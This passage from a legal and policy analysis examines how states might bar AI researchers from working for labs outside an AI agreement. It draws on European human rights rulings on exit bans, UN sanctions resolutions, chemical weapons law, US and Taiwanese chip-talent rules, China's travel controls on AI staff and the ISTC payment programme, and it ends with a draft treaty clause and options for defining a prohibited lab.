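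Ten more people won at the European Court of Human Rights in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). One of them, Mr Boldyrev, had often visited his parents in Estonia while he was still working with secrets. After he left the job, the authorities did not let him see his sick mother or attend her funeral, and a Moscow court held that her health was "of no legal significance". The European Court found it odd that Russia restricted people least when their knowledge of secrets was most recent. It also rejected the argument that the applicants had given up their right to leave the country by signing their contracts, because these were standard forms whose terms they could not influence.

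The victories changed very little inside Russia. The law was still in force in 2018, and *Resolution CM/ResDH(2019)165* (2019) recorded that the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the court's judgments, was still examining what general changes Russia had to make. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Bartik and Soltysyak each received 3,000 euros for their distress, well after the bans had done what the government wanted. Awards that small might not deter a state determined to keep its AI engineers at home.

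### A former lab employee

Imagine a woman who spent four years training large models at a lab that has closed under an AI agreement. She has returned her laptop, but she remembers which training methods worked and which ones wasted six months. She wants to move to a country that has not joined the agreement.

If a government stops an AI researcher from leaving because of what she knows, it will lose on the reasoning in *Bartik*, because she can explain a training method on a video call from home. The government's position is in some ways worse than Russia's was in that case, because most of what she knows is a company's commercial secret rather than a state secret.

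The government would have a stronger case if it objected to the work the researcher plans to do abroad. A foreign lab wants years of her work as well as her secrets, and working alongside a team is probably much more useful than a few calls. She could do some of that work online without leaving, so an exit ban wouldn't stop all of it. But the police could arrest her if she worked for the lab from home, whereas the lab's host country would protect her if she moved there. Russia could not make this argument about Bartik, who wanted to travel to see his sick father.

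The rulings do not settle whether this would be enough, because all of them concern private trips rather than departures to take up prohibited work. In 2011 the court noted that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine restricted permanent emigration by people who had known state secrets, but not their holidays or family visits. It did not criticise those rules, but nobody had asked it to rule on them.

In a closer case, the US government in 1979 revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation in 1981 because of what Agee was doing with his knowledge, whereas Bartik and Soltysyak won their cases because Russia had relied only on what they knew.

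A ban on the former lab employee would therefore need evidence specific to her, such as an offer from a prohibited lab, and a time limit that matched the risk. A five-year ban was too long for rocket secrets, given how little it did to protect them, and knowledge about training AI models goes out of date much faster. A standard clause in her old employment contract accepting a ban would not help the government much.

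Paying a person while she is under the restriction might help justify it, because the applicants in the *Berkovich* case received no compensation for their restrictions after they left their jobs. MIRI's proposal to fund former AI developers' move into safer work would also serve this purpose, although payment cannot justify a ban that does not work.

### Whether a Council order changes the answer

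Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a Security Council order would seem to override the right to leave. European courts could have confirmed this in several cases about UN sanctions lists, but they chose to decide those cases on other grounds, usually against the government.

The UN put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia, on its al-Qaida sanctions list in October 2001, and an EU regulation froze his assets. Because EU members had to obey the Security Council, a lower EU court would review the regulation only against a few rules of international law so basic that no state may break them. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that decision in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008).

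The judges reasoned that they were reviewing only the EU's regulation, so the UN Security Council's resolution kept its primacy in international law. The regulation had to respect fundamental rights like any other EU act. Nobody had told Kadi what the evidence against him was, so he could not defend himself, and the court annulled the freeze as it applied to him. But it kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. It also accepted that officials need not warn people before freezing their money, and that the freeze on Kadi's money might turn out to be justified.

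*Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) is more relevant to engineers than *Kadi* because it concerned movement rather than money. Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian businessman born in 1931, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave in Switzerland. When the UN put him on its list, Switzerland had to refuse him entry and transit. He could no longer leave his town lawfully, even to visit the rest of Italy, and for at least six years he missed family events and had trouble seeing his doctors. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 without finding anything against him, but he stayed on the list until 2009.

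The European Court of Human Rights presumes that the Security Council does not intend states to violate human rights, so it reads an ambiguous resolution in the way that avoids a conflict. It could not do this in Nada v. Switzerland, because the resolution explicitly required states to keep listed people out. The court therefore examined how much freedom Switzerland had in carrying out the resolution. It found that this freedom was "admittedly limited but nevertheless real", and held that Switzerland had violated Nada's right to private and family life by not using it. The Swiss authorities could have done more to adapt the ban to his age and his home in an enclave, or at least helped him seek a broader exemption.

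Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska (2012), in *Nada v. Switzerland, Joint Concurring Opinion*, agreed that Switzerland had violated Nada's rights but had considerable doubts that the UN Security Council resolutions had left it any latitude. Their doubts are reasonable. The majority seems to have looked hard for latitude, and finding it allowed them to avoid deciding whether the UN Charter or the European Convention on Human Rights takes precedence.

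*Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned a man on a UN sanctions list whom the UN considered a former head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. The Swiss courts checked only that he was on the list and that the assets were his before allowing their confiscation. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland by 15 votes to 2, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *ECHR finding that UN sanctions in Switzerland incompatible with international human rights*. The court held that, unless a Security Council resolution clearly excludes judicial review, national courts must be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary. It again did not decide whether the UN Charter takes precedence.

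The Swiss government had warned that such rulings would leave states with contradictory duties. The complaint is fair, since Switzerland can't amend the UN's list. The court answered that the duties did not contradict each other, because nothing in the resolution stopped Swiss judges from looking at the evidence.

The UN Human Rights Committee reached a similar result under Article 12 itself. A Belgian couple, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, were on the al-Qaida list because Belgium had put their names forward before it finished investigating them. In 2008 the committee found violations of their freedom of movement and their right to privacy and reputation (UN Human Rights Committee, *Follow-up of the Human Rights Committee on individual communications*, 2009). Milanovic called the decision a missed opportunity to clarify whether Council resolutions can prevail over human rights treaties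 (*The Human Rights Committee's Views in Sayadi v. Belgium*, 2009).

A Security Council order about AI staff would therefore change the answer less than Article 103 suggests, at least in Europe. It would help a government show a legitimate aim. But if the order followed Resolution 2178 and left states to write the offence and choose the penalties, they would have far more latitude than Switzerland had with Nada, and their courts would expect them to use it. The Council could instead name particular engineers and explicitly order states to stop them from leaving, with no exceptions and no access to a court. No European court has yet said how it would treat such an order.

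Any list of prohibited labs would need a way to challenge it. Al Barakaat, a Swedish foundation, won alongside Kadi, so organisations as well as individuals can contest a listing. After years of criticism and lawsuits over its procedures, the Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. Drafters of an AI list could include such an office from the start.

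### How governments misused the laws

The resolution on foreign fighters applies in many countries whose courts would never issue a ruling like *Kadi*. The UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights writes to governments about alleged abuses. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue* (2019) reports that 66 percent of the relevant letters sent since the post was created concerned the use of counter-terrorism and similar security measures against civil society, rising to 68 percent over the previous two years.

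These figures cover security laws of every kind, of which foreign fighter laws are only a small part. They also depend on which cases reach the UN, and an activist with a lawyer in Geneva is probably more likely to prompt a letter than a shopkeeper whom the police have wrongly accused. Still, Ní Aoláin, who held the post at the time, had written to enough governments to recognise a pattern. She concluded in a report to the Human Rights Council that the shrinking space for civil society was "indisputably linked" to the growth of security measures.

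Her successor, Ben Saul, made similar findings. In 2024 he condemned overly broad terrorism offences used against political opponents, journalists, minorities and students, according to Atalayar. He later warned the Human Rights Council that governments were also misusing counter-terrorism sanctions against opponents and activists, according to the Geneva International Centre for Justice's *HRC58*.

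Tunisia is the clearest case involving the right to leave. By one estimate that Duffy cites, about 6,000 Tunisians went to fight in Syria, more than from any other country. From 2013 the authorities stopped thousands of people, many of them under 35, from flying out, often without a court order or written explanation. For a time border police told young adults to bring their father's permission. This method fails nearly every part of the Article 12 test, although some of the people stopped may well have been on their way to Syria.

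Duffy finds that the special measures against foreign fighters also harmed aid workers and human rights defenders, and that they have begun to spread into other areas of security and organised crime. An AI rule could spread in the same way. Many governments resent losing their best programmers, and because most kinds of software now use machine learning, an official could describe almost any programmer as an AI risk.

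Defenders of Resolution 2178 reply that it forbids all this because, as the Charity & Security Network noted, it requires states to respect human rights. Duffy acknowledges that the resolution makes this requirement explicit, unlike the 2001 resolution, but sees a substantial gap between theory and practice.

The reply is legally correct, and the clause is more useful than its critics allow. European judges read such a clause as evidence that the Council wanted them to protect rights, so a European government cannot blame the Council for its own excesses. In a country without independent courts, enforcement of the clause depends on the Council and its monitors, and the Council does not appear to have penalised any state for applying the resolution too harshly. A similar clause in an AI resolution would probably help engineers in countries such as Sweden, but not those in countries without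 independent courts, who would need it most.

### Comparing an exit ban, an employer ban and a licence

A government has at least three ways to keep its engineers out of a prohibited lab:

| Measure | What the engineer may still do | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on leaving the country | Take permitted jobs at home | Blocks holidays and family visits, while knowledge can still cross the border |
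| Ban on joining a named employer | Travel, emigrate and take any other lawful job | Depends on a fair list, and makes no allowance for harmless jobs at the lab |
| Licence for AI work abroad | Travel, and take any job the state approves | Makes many people ask permission, and officials can delay or refuse unfairly |

The exit ban intrudes most and is the hardest to justify. It is also the measure that Russia lost with.

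The choice between a licence requirement and an employer ban is less clear. A licence requirement is less strict on an engineer who wants to join a prohibited lab, because the government might grant permission. But everyone who wants an AI job abroad would have to apply, including thousands of people who pose no risk. The Human Rights Committee has criticised states for making people seek official permission to change their residence, and for long delays in issuing travel documents. A badly run licence office could restrict more people than an employer ban would.

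An employer ban restricts only people who would work for a listed lab, and it fits its purpose better than either alternative. It covers engineers who work for the lab remotely, so it avoids the flaw that defeated the Russian bans. It is also precise, since anyone can check whether an employer is on the list before signing a contract. Under Article 12 alone, it is probably the easiest of the three to justify. It restricts the right to work more than the alternatives do, but only for a handful of employers.

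The best version would combine a ban on working for named labs with a licence for exceptions. A researcher offered a job testing a lab's models for dangerous behaviour could apply for a licence, and so could an accountant. Officials would have to consider each application and give reasons for a refusal, which the Russian authorities never did for Bartik.

A determined government will object that an employer ban does not work once the engineer is safely abroad. This objection would matter in court because Article 12 requires the least intrusive measure only among those that might achieve the purpose. It could justify taking the passport of a particular person who has accepted a job at a listed lab, much as judges hold the passports of suspects who might flee, but not keeping every former lab employee in the country in case one of them takes such a job.

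## Other laws that bar nationals from working for foreign programmes

Governments restricted their nationals' work for foreign programmes long before Resolution 2178. Some of those laws suit AI research better than the travel offence does, because legislators wrote them for chemists and engineers, who mostly use their skills in lawful jobs.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. Under Article VII(1)(c), each party must extend its criminal law to banned activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty, explains that parties must write this into their laws explicitly. The treaty therefore required parties to apply their criminal law to nationals abroad, known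 as active nationality jurisdiction, 17 years before the Security Council imposed the same requirement for terrorist travel.

If a Dutch chemist took a job at a nerve gas plant in North Korea, which has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the convention would still require the Netherlands to be able to prosecute the chemist. The ban also covers anyone who assists, encourages or induces others to do what the treaty forbids, so a Dutch engineer who knowingly designed the plant's pipework could also be prosecuted. A prosecutor would not have to show that either of them had joined a listed organisation or planned to hurt anybody.

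An AI agreement could copy this clause almost unchanged. It would extend the research bans in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to members' nationals in non-party states. The convention defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, because ordinary factories use many of the same toxic chemicals. A limit on computing power would be clearer than a definition based on purpose, but it only works for training runs, and nobody has a comparable measure for research into better algorithms.

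Parties were slow to pass the necessary laws. By November 1998, only 40 of 119 had told the OPCW what they had done, and just 18 of the laws it reviewed applied to nationals abroad. By July 2025, 132 of 193 parties had reported a law that did, and nine more had reported one that partly did, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The total of 132 was only ten higher than in 2013. The other 52 parties, more than a quarter, had reported no such law 28 years after the treaty took effect. Some of them may have laws they haven't reported, since the figures depend on what governments submit.

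These gaps have probably done little harm, because few people want to make nerve gas. Gaps of the same size would matter more for AI, where a banned job might be the best-paid one an engineer is ever offered.

The OPCW counts laws, not trials, which are rare. The best-known conviction of a businessman for supplying a foreign chemical weapons programme is that of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader who sold Iraq a key ingredient of mustard gas in the 1980s. In 2007 a Dutch appeal court sentenced him to 17 years for complicity in war crimes, and the case did not involve the convention. He had lived in Baghdad for more than a decade, out of reach of the police, and went home only when the 2003 invasion removed the government that had sheltered him.

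The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires its members to ban biological weapons on their territory and wherever else they have jurisdiction or control. It has no clause requiring them to extend the ban to their nationals abroad, though later conferences have urged them to do so.

### Germans who help weapons programmes abroad

Germany tightened its law in 1990, after a German company, Imhausen-Chemie, was found to have helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Anyone who develops or produces chemical or biological weapons, or encourages somebody else to do so, now normally faces at least two years in prison, according to iuscomp's English text of the *War Weapons Control Act*. A person who helps through gross negligence can get up to three years.

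All of this applies to Germans abroad. The current wording, in Lexmea's *Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz*, adds that it applies regardless of the law where they act. Any AI law would need the same provision, because many countries punish what their nationals do abroad only if it is also a crime there. A government that hosts a frontier lab is very unlikely to make working at the lab a crime.

The rules on nuclear weapons are narrower. A German working on them abroad commits an offence under the act only if the work endangers Germany's security or peaceful relations between nations, or considerably endangers Germany's foreign relations. The act also exempts weapons that NATO members control. The act therefore allows a German physicist to help build an American warhead but not an Iranian one. A ban on working for labs outside an AI agreement would likewise depend on which programme a person works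 for rather than on the type of work.

People who destroy these weapons or develop protection against them are also exempt. Drafters of an AI law would presumably want a similar exemption for safety research. It would be harder to write, because someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities may also show its developers how to improve it.

Germany uses trade rules to cover less direct help. An ordinance that went before the Bundestag requires a permit for technical assistance related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Another ordinance, which Jurawelt reproduces, forbids Germans abroad from moving the most tightly controlled chemicals to or from states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

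### Council measures on Southern Rhodesia and North Korea

The Security Council has also told states to keep their nationals' help from particular governments. Unlike the legislative resolutions, these measures each dealt with one country, and the wording became stricter over time:

| Resolution | Verb | What states were to do | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 253 (1968), Southern Rhodesia, paragraph 8 | calls upon | Prevent their nationals and people on their territory from encouraging emigration there | Request |
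| 1718 (2006), North Korea, paragraph 8(c) | decides | Prevent their nationals from giving technical training, advice or services related to prohibited weapons | Order |
| 2270 (2016), North Korea, paragraph 17 | decides | Prevent their nationals from teaching North Koreans sensitive subjects | Order |
| 2321 (2016), North Korea, paragraph 11 | decides | Suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people whom North Korea sponsors | Order |

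Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in 1965. The UN Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In the same resolution, it asked states to take "all possible measures" to stop people from promoting emigration to Rhodesia, because the government depended on attracting white settlers.

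This request probably created no binding duty. The Council began the paragraphs on trade and on refusing entry to people with Rhodesian passports with "decides", so its weaker verb for emigration looks deliberate. The Council also aimed the emigration paragraph at recruiters and advertisers, and did not ask states to punish emigrants.

It does not seem to have worked. More white people moved to Rhodesia than left in every year from 1968 to 1975, and the flow reversed only when the guerrilla war got worse and the government called up more men to fight. South Africa and Portugal had refused to apply the sanctions, which made Rhodesia easy to reach and to trade with.

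The orders on North Korea are a much better model for AI. Resolution 1718 requires Ukraine to prevent a Ukrainian rocket engineer from advising the missile programme, whether the engineer is in Pyongyang or on the telephone in Dnipro. If the Security Council applied the same rule to AI training runs, it would bind every UN member and apply whether or not anyone travelled. States could also choose how to comply, since the resolution requires them to prevent the help but not to make it a crime.

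Under Resolution 2270, states' nationals may not teach North Koreans subjects that could help the country's weapons programmes, including "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences".

Resolution 2321 added exceptions. Medical exchanges may continue. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, the Council's sanctions committee must approve each project. In other fields, a state can go ahead with a project if it decides that the project will not help the weapons programmes and tells the committee in advance. A rule on AI staff could divide the work similarly, with a UN committee handling only applications to do the most dangerous research.

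Compliance was uneven. The UN's panel of experts on the sanctions kept finding universities whose staff published papers with North Korean scientists. It could find them partly because a scientific paper lists its authors and their employers. Frontier labs usually disclose less than that about their best work. The panel closed in 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal.

### American engineers in Chinese chip factories

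Export controls normally apply to goods. If a machine contains enough American technology, the US government can require a licence to send it abroad, whoever the sender is. Controls on goods do not cover an American engineer who flies to Wuhan taking only her experience. In 2018 Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to control what "US persons" do anywhere in the world to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services.

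On 7 October 2022 the department applied this power to China's advanced chip industry. It said that chips from the most advanced Chinese factories might contribute to those weapons or to military intelligence, so it could control help to those factories without having to show what any particular chip was for. It identified the factories by technical thresholds, such as making processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better. US persons now needed a licence to ship, transfer or service anything used to develop or make chips there, even if the item had no American content, and the department would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories.

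"US persons" are American citizens and green card holders anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. The rule therefore covered a Taiwanese engineer with a green card who worked in Shanghai, and a French engineer on a business trip to California.

Americans could still lawfully work for Chinese chipmakers, and the department explained later that month that the rule did not cover clerical work. But a senior engineer can hardly do the job without approving a delivery or having a machine repaired. Violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so most companies acted before they knew exactly what the rule covered.

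ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff within days to stop serving customers in China. Two American equipment makers, KLA and Lam Research, withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a chipmaker in Wuhan. The *Financial Times* reported that Yangtze Memory had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave.

Foreign fighter laws never produced compliance this fast. Equipment makers had lawyers, records of who worked where and a lot of American business to lose, while a young man planning to join ISIL had none of these. A frontier lab in a non-party state would fall somewhere between the two. If it needed chips or customers from the coalition, it would probably dismiss the coalition's nationals without being forced to, but it would have no reason to do so if the coalition had already cut it off.

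A widespread online rumour that every American in China's chip industry had resigned overnight was false. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 Chinese chip companies, and they did not all make the same choice. Gerald Yin, founder of the equipment maker AMEC, kept his job and by 2025 had given up his American citizenship for Chinese.

People can avoid any rule based on nationality by renouncing their citizenship. Few engineers would do this for a job, but those with family in the host country might, and they may be the ones a foreign lab most wants. Resolution 2178 is harder to avoid this way because its travel offence also covers anyone who leaves a state's territory.

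Nobody can say how much the loss of people hurt the Chinese factories, because the United States restricted the machines and software they needed on the same day. The restrictions did not stop the factories from making advanced chips. By August 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

The Commerce Department revised the rule in October 2023. It extended the rule to more countries under American arms embargoes and exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in friendly countries. Americans could then do work for the Dutch company ASML that they were still barred from doing for the Chinese company Yangtze Memory.

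The rule stayed in force after the change of president in January 2025. That May the department warned that US persons may also need a licence to help train AI models for Chinese parties if they know the models are meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. American law already restricts some work for foreign AI developers, but the restriction depends on what the model is for, so it would not cover work for a lab building superintelligence to sell to businesses.

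### Former soldiers and Taiwanese chip workers

In October 2022 Britain warned that China had recruited as many as 30 of its former military pilots to train Chinese forces. Australia shared this concern and passed a law in 2024. Certain former defence staff must now get permission before they work for a foreign military or government, and they risk up to 20 years in prison if they don't. Other citizens and permanent residents need permission to train a foreign military in tactics or in the use of controlled technology. The government exempted work for the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

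Australia's law names the countries for which people may work freely and requires a permit for the rest. An AI version could exempt every member of the agreement, which would spare governments the diplomatic trouble of listing particular labs. But they would have to process many more permit applications.

The United States had relied on its arms export law for such cases. In October 2022 Australian police arrested Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot who had become an Australian citizen, because American prosecutors accused him of training Chinese military pilots without a licence about a decade earlier. He denies it. His lawyers argued against extradition because the alleged conduct was not a crime in Australia at the time. Terrorism cases also face this problem, known as dual criminality. Australia's attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024, and he challenged the decision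 in court.

Taiwan's rules are a closer precedent for AI because they deal with civilian engineers in a commercial industry. *Business Weekly*, a Taiwanese magazine, estimated in 2019 that more than 3,000 of the island's chip engineers had gone to mainland Chinese companies. In 2021 the labour ministry told recruitment firms to take down advertisements for jobs in China.

A year later, parliament made it a crime to steal core technologies for a foreign power, with sentences of up to 12 years. It also required people who work on such technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before visiting mainland China, both during the job and for up to three years after leaving it. Someone who goes without approval can be fined up to 10 million Taiwan dollars (roughly 300,000 US dollars). The public funding gives the government a stronger case for restricting these people than it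 would have for restricting the staff of a wholly private lab.

Investigators have mostly pursued the recruiters. In March 2025 they said they were investigating 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, for poaching engineers through firms that hid their Chinese ownership. They had handled more than 100 such cases since the end of 2020. The number of cases suggests that the ban on advertisements led some employers to recruit covertly, although it may have deterred less determined ones.

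### China's controls on AI staff

China has the closest thing to a travel ban on AI engineers. Its government agencies have begun requiring leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

Academics, public employees and executives at state-owned companies in China have faced passport holds for years, but Fortune (2026) notes that extending them to private companies is new. Some AI engineers previously only had to report their plans before travelling, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials reportedly consider a person's importance to China's AI ambitions as well as their employer and rank, so engineers cannot look up whether the controls apply to them.

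Chinese officials had earlier warned AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, they feared leaks, the loss of intellectual property, and that Washington might detain executives as bargaining chips.

Since September 2026 the controls have also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. It is unclear whether this applies to the relatives of everyone under the controls. A relative who stays at home gives a traveller a strong reason to come back, which may be the purpose of the rule. But the rule also restricts people who may know nothing about AI, and it is hard to see how that could pass the necessity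 test for limits on the right to leave.

China's new exit and entry rules took effect on 15 September. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to bar citizens from leaving if they violate rules on export control or technology transfer in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The article sets no maximum length for such a ban, whereas people who harm national security through crimes abroad face a ban of six months to three years after they return.

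Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they imposed the ban and how to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception would very likely apply to an engineer suspected of leaking AI secrets.

The National Immigration Administration replied that the rules put no extra limits on ordinary citizens who travel for tourism, family visits, study or business, according to *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator likewise said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities.

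Experts disagree about how far Article 4 goes. A professor at China's police university told Global Times that it requires both a violation and a possible danger to security. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, reads the rules as a clear legal basis for exit bans on security grounds even where nobody has violated a particular regulation. The wording fits the professor's reading better. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, points out in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn only from actual cases how widely China applies the rules.

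If the professor is right, though, Article 4 cannot be the basis for the travel approvals, which apply to AI staff who have broken no rule. China already had a broader power under its 2012 exit and entry law, which lets central government departments stop any citizen from leaving if the departure might harm national security or interests. The official assurances are about the new rules and don't explain the reported controls on AI staff and their families.

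Global Times also compared the rules to American and Australian powers over passports. The comparison is partly fair. The United States revoked Philip Agee's passport, but he could read the government's reasons and take his case to the Supreme Court. A deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council said the new rules "legalise" practices that had no legal basis before, according to The Express Tribune's *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026). He was particularly worried about Taiwanese who work in technology on the mainland.

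China's Export Control Law of 2020 also covers Chinese citizens who supply controlled technology or services to foreign organisations or people. Its definition is not limited to citizens living in China, so as written it could apply to a Chinese engineer in California, much as the American chip rule applies to an American in Wuhan. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, rules on foreign investment have since July 2026 also restricted sending technical staff abroad, or organising people to work there, in connection with prohibited exports.

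Much of the concern came after the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. China reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving the country in March 2026, blocked the deal in April and made Meta undo it.

It is too early to tell whether the controls keep talent in China or push some of it out. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg's report on the families suggests that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. A graduate who expects to become important enough to restrict has an incentive to leave before that happens. A UN rule that applied only to established experts would create the same incentive.

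### Keeping foreigners away from the models

China uses travel approvals to keep its experts away from foreigners. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to American frontier models, and left American engineers free to travel. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and could restore them only on 1 July, according to an October 2026 article in *Lawfare*.

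Controls on technology can still affect who gets a job. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so a lab may need a licence before a foreign employee can work on it. This is awkward for American labs, which employ many foreigners. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that labs can protect national security and keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet staff according to risk.

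The American and Chinese governments each want to keep an advantage over the other. Neither government's controls are based on the view that frontier AI is too dangerous for anyone to build, and an engineer who obeys both sets of controls can still build it in their own country. An AI agreement would require deciding which people and which knowledge matter. Both governments have experience of this, but they might be reluctant to share what they have learned with each other.

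### Paying weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were paid little or nothing. In late 1992, Russian security officers at a Moscow airport stopped dozens of people, including missile engineers from the Makeyev design bureau, from leaving for North Korea. Western governments could not rely on Russia to catch every such group, so they tried to give the scientists a reason to stay.

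That November the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which opened in 1994. Teams of former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, foreign governments chose which ones to fund, and the centre paid the scientists directly and free of tax, so that their institutes and the Russian treasury could not take a share. Over about two decades it spent roughly $850 million supporting more than 2,700 projects and 70,000 scientists and engineers. That is about $12,000 a person in total, but in Russia in the 1990s even a small grant could exceed an ordinary salary.

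The best evidence of the ISTC's effect comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and that those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. However, the study covered Western assistance in general, not only the ISTC, and measured only what scientists said they would consider. Scientists who win foreign grants may also differ from those who do not, for instance by having better prospects at home.

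A study of another programme avoids part of that problem. In the early 1990s, the financier George Soros paid for grants of about $500 to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared applicants just above and just below the threshold for an award, who were otherwise much alike. The grants more than doubled the recipients' publications and made them more likely to remain in science. Those who remained in science did not necessarily stay in Russia, but a scientist with paid work has less need to accept an offer from North Korea.

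The money did not stop everyone. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert with a background in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. The press identified him as a former Soviet scientist, who denied helping Iran develop weapons. Critics of the ISTC also complained that many recipients kept their jobs at military institutes, so Western money might indirectly support Russian weapons research. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

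Paying researchers to turn down foreign jobs avoids most of the legal difficulties of a ban. It restricts nobody's right to leave, requires no evidence from abroad and works on people whose governments would never prosecute them. MIRI's similar proposal for former AI developers would probably cost far more than the ISTC did. If 1,000 researchers each needed $1 million a year to turn down a foreign lab, the bill would be $1 billion a year, more than the ISTC spent in two decades. States that had agreed to halt frontier AI out of fear of extinction could easily afford that. They would have more trouble deciding whom to pay, since anyone could ask for money by threatening to take a job abroad.

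## What a duty covering AI lab staff would say and whom it would reach

Payments only keep researchers who accept them. To stop the others, an AI agreement would need a criminal offence, and the travel offence in paragraph 6(a) of Resolution 2178 is the obvious text to adapt. A drafter could replace the terrorist purpose with work for a prohibited lab, but the offence would still cover only travel, and AI staff can do much of their work remotely.

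### An illustrative clause

The following wording is the author's own. No government or organisation has proposed it.

All States shall make it a serious criminal offence for their nationals, wherever they are, and for anyone on their territory, to do technical work on general-purpose AI for an enterprise in another State that they know is on the Committee's list. The offence covers both in-person and remote work. The Committee may list an enterprise only if it has trained, or is preparing to train, a model above the agreed computing limit. States may license safety research. The offence does not cover work done in the six months after the listing, or anyone who reports the enterprise's work to the authorities before coming under investigation.

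Like paragraph 6(a), the clause puts the duty on states and covers their nationals and other people on their territory, but it does not require travel, and it relies on a list instead of the person's purpose.

### Defining the prohibited lab

A computing limit looks like the clearest definition. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times.

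A rule based on the size of a training run works for a government with inspectors inside the data centre, but it works badly for an employee, who may clean training data without knowing how large the run will be. A prosecutor would also have to prove the size of the run even though no inspector had entered the building.

A fixed limit also goes out of date, because a lab could stay under it and keep improving its models with better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third. At that rate, after three years a training run of less than 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations could match one that had needed 10<sup>24</sup>.

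The alternative is to prohibit certain kinds of research. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts four: methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that avoid monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. A technical body would sort this research into "controlled" and "prohibited" work and could change the definitions.

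That flexibility suits inspectors better than criminal courts. An engineer often can't know whether an experiment will make a model much more capable, because the experiment is meant to find that out. The technical body would answer researchers' questions about the boundary. Someone who asked first could show a judge the answer, but someone already working for a lab outside the agreement probably wouldn't ask.

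Including chips would also extend the rule to far more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, most of them presumably not researchers. If the duty is aimed at talent flight, there is little reason to cover chip workers, whom export controls already restrict to some extent.

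A list of named labs is the easiest definition to use in court. Its main weakness is that a lab can change its name or hire through a subsidiary, and a secret military programme may have no public name. UN sanctions lists partly deal with this by recording aliases.

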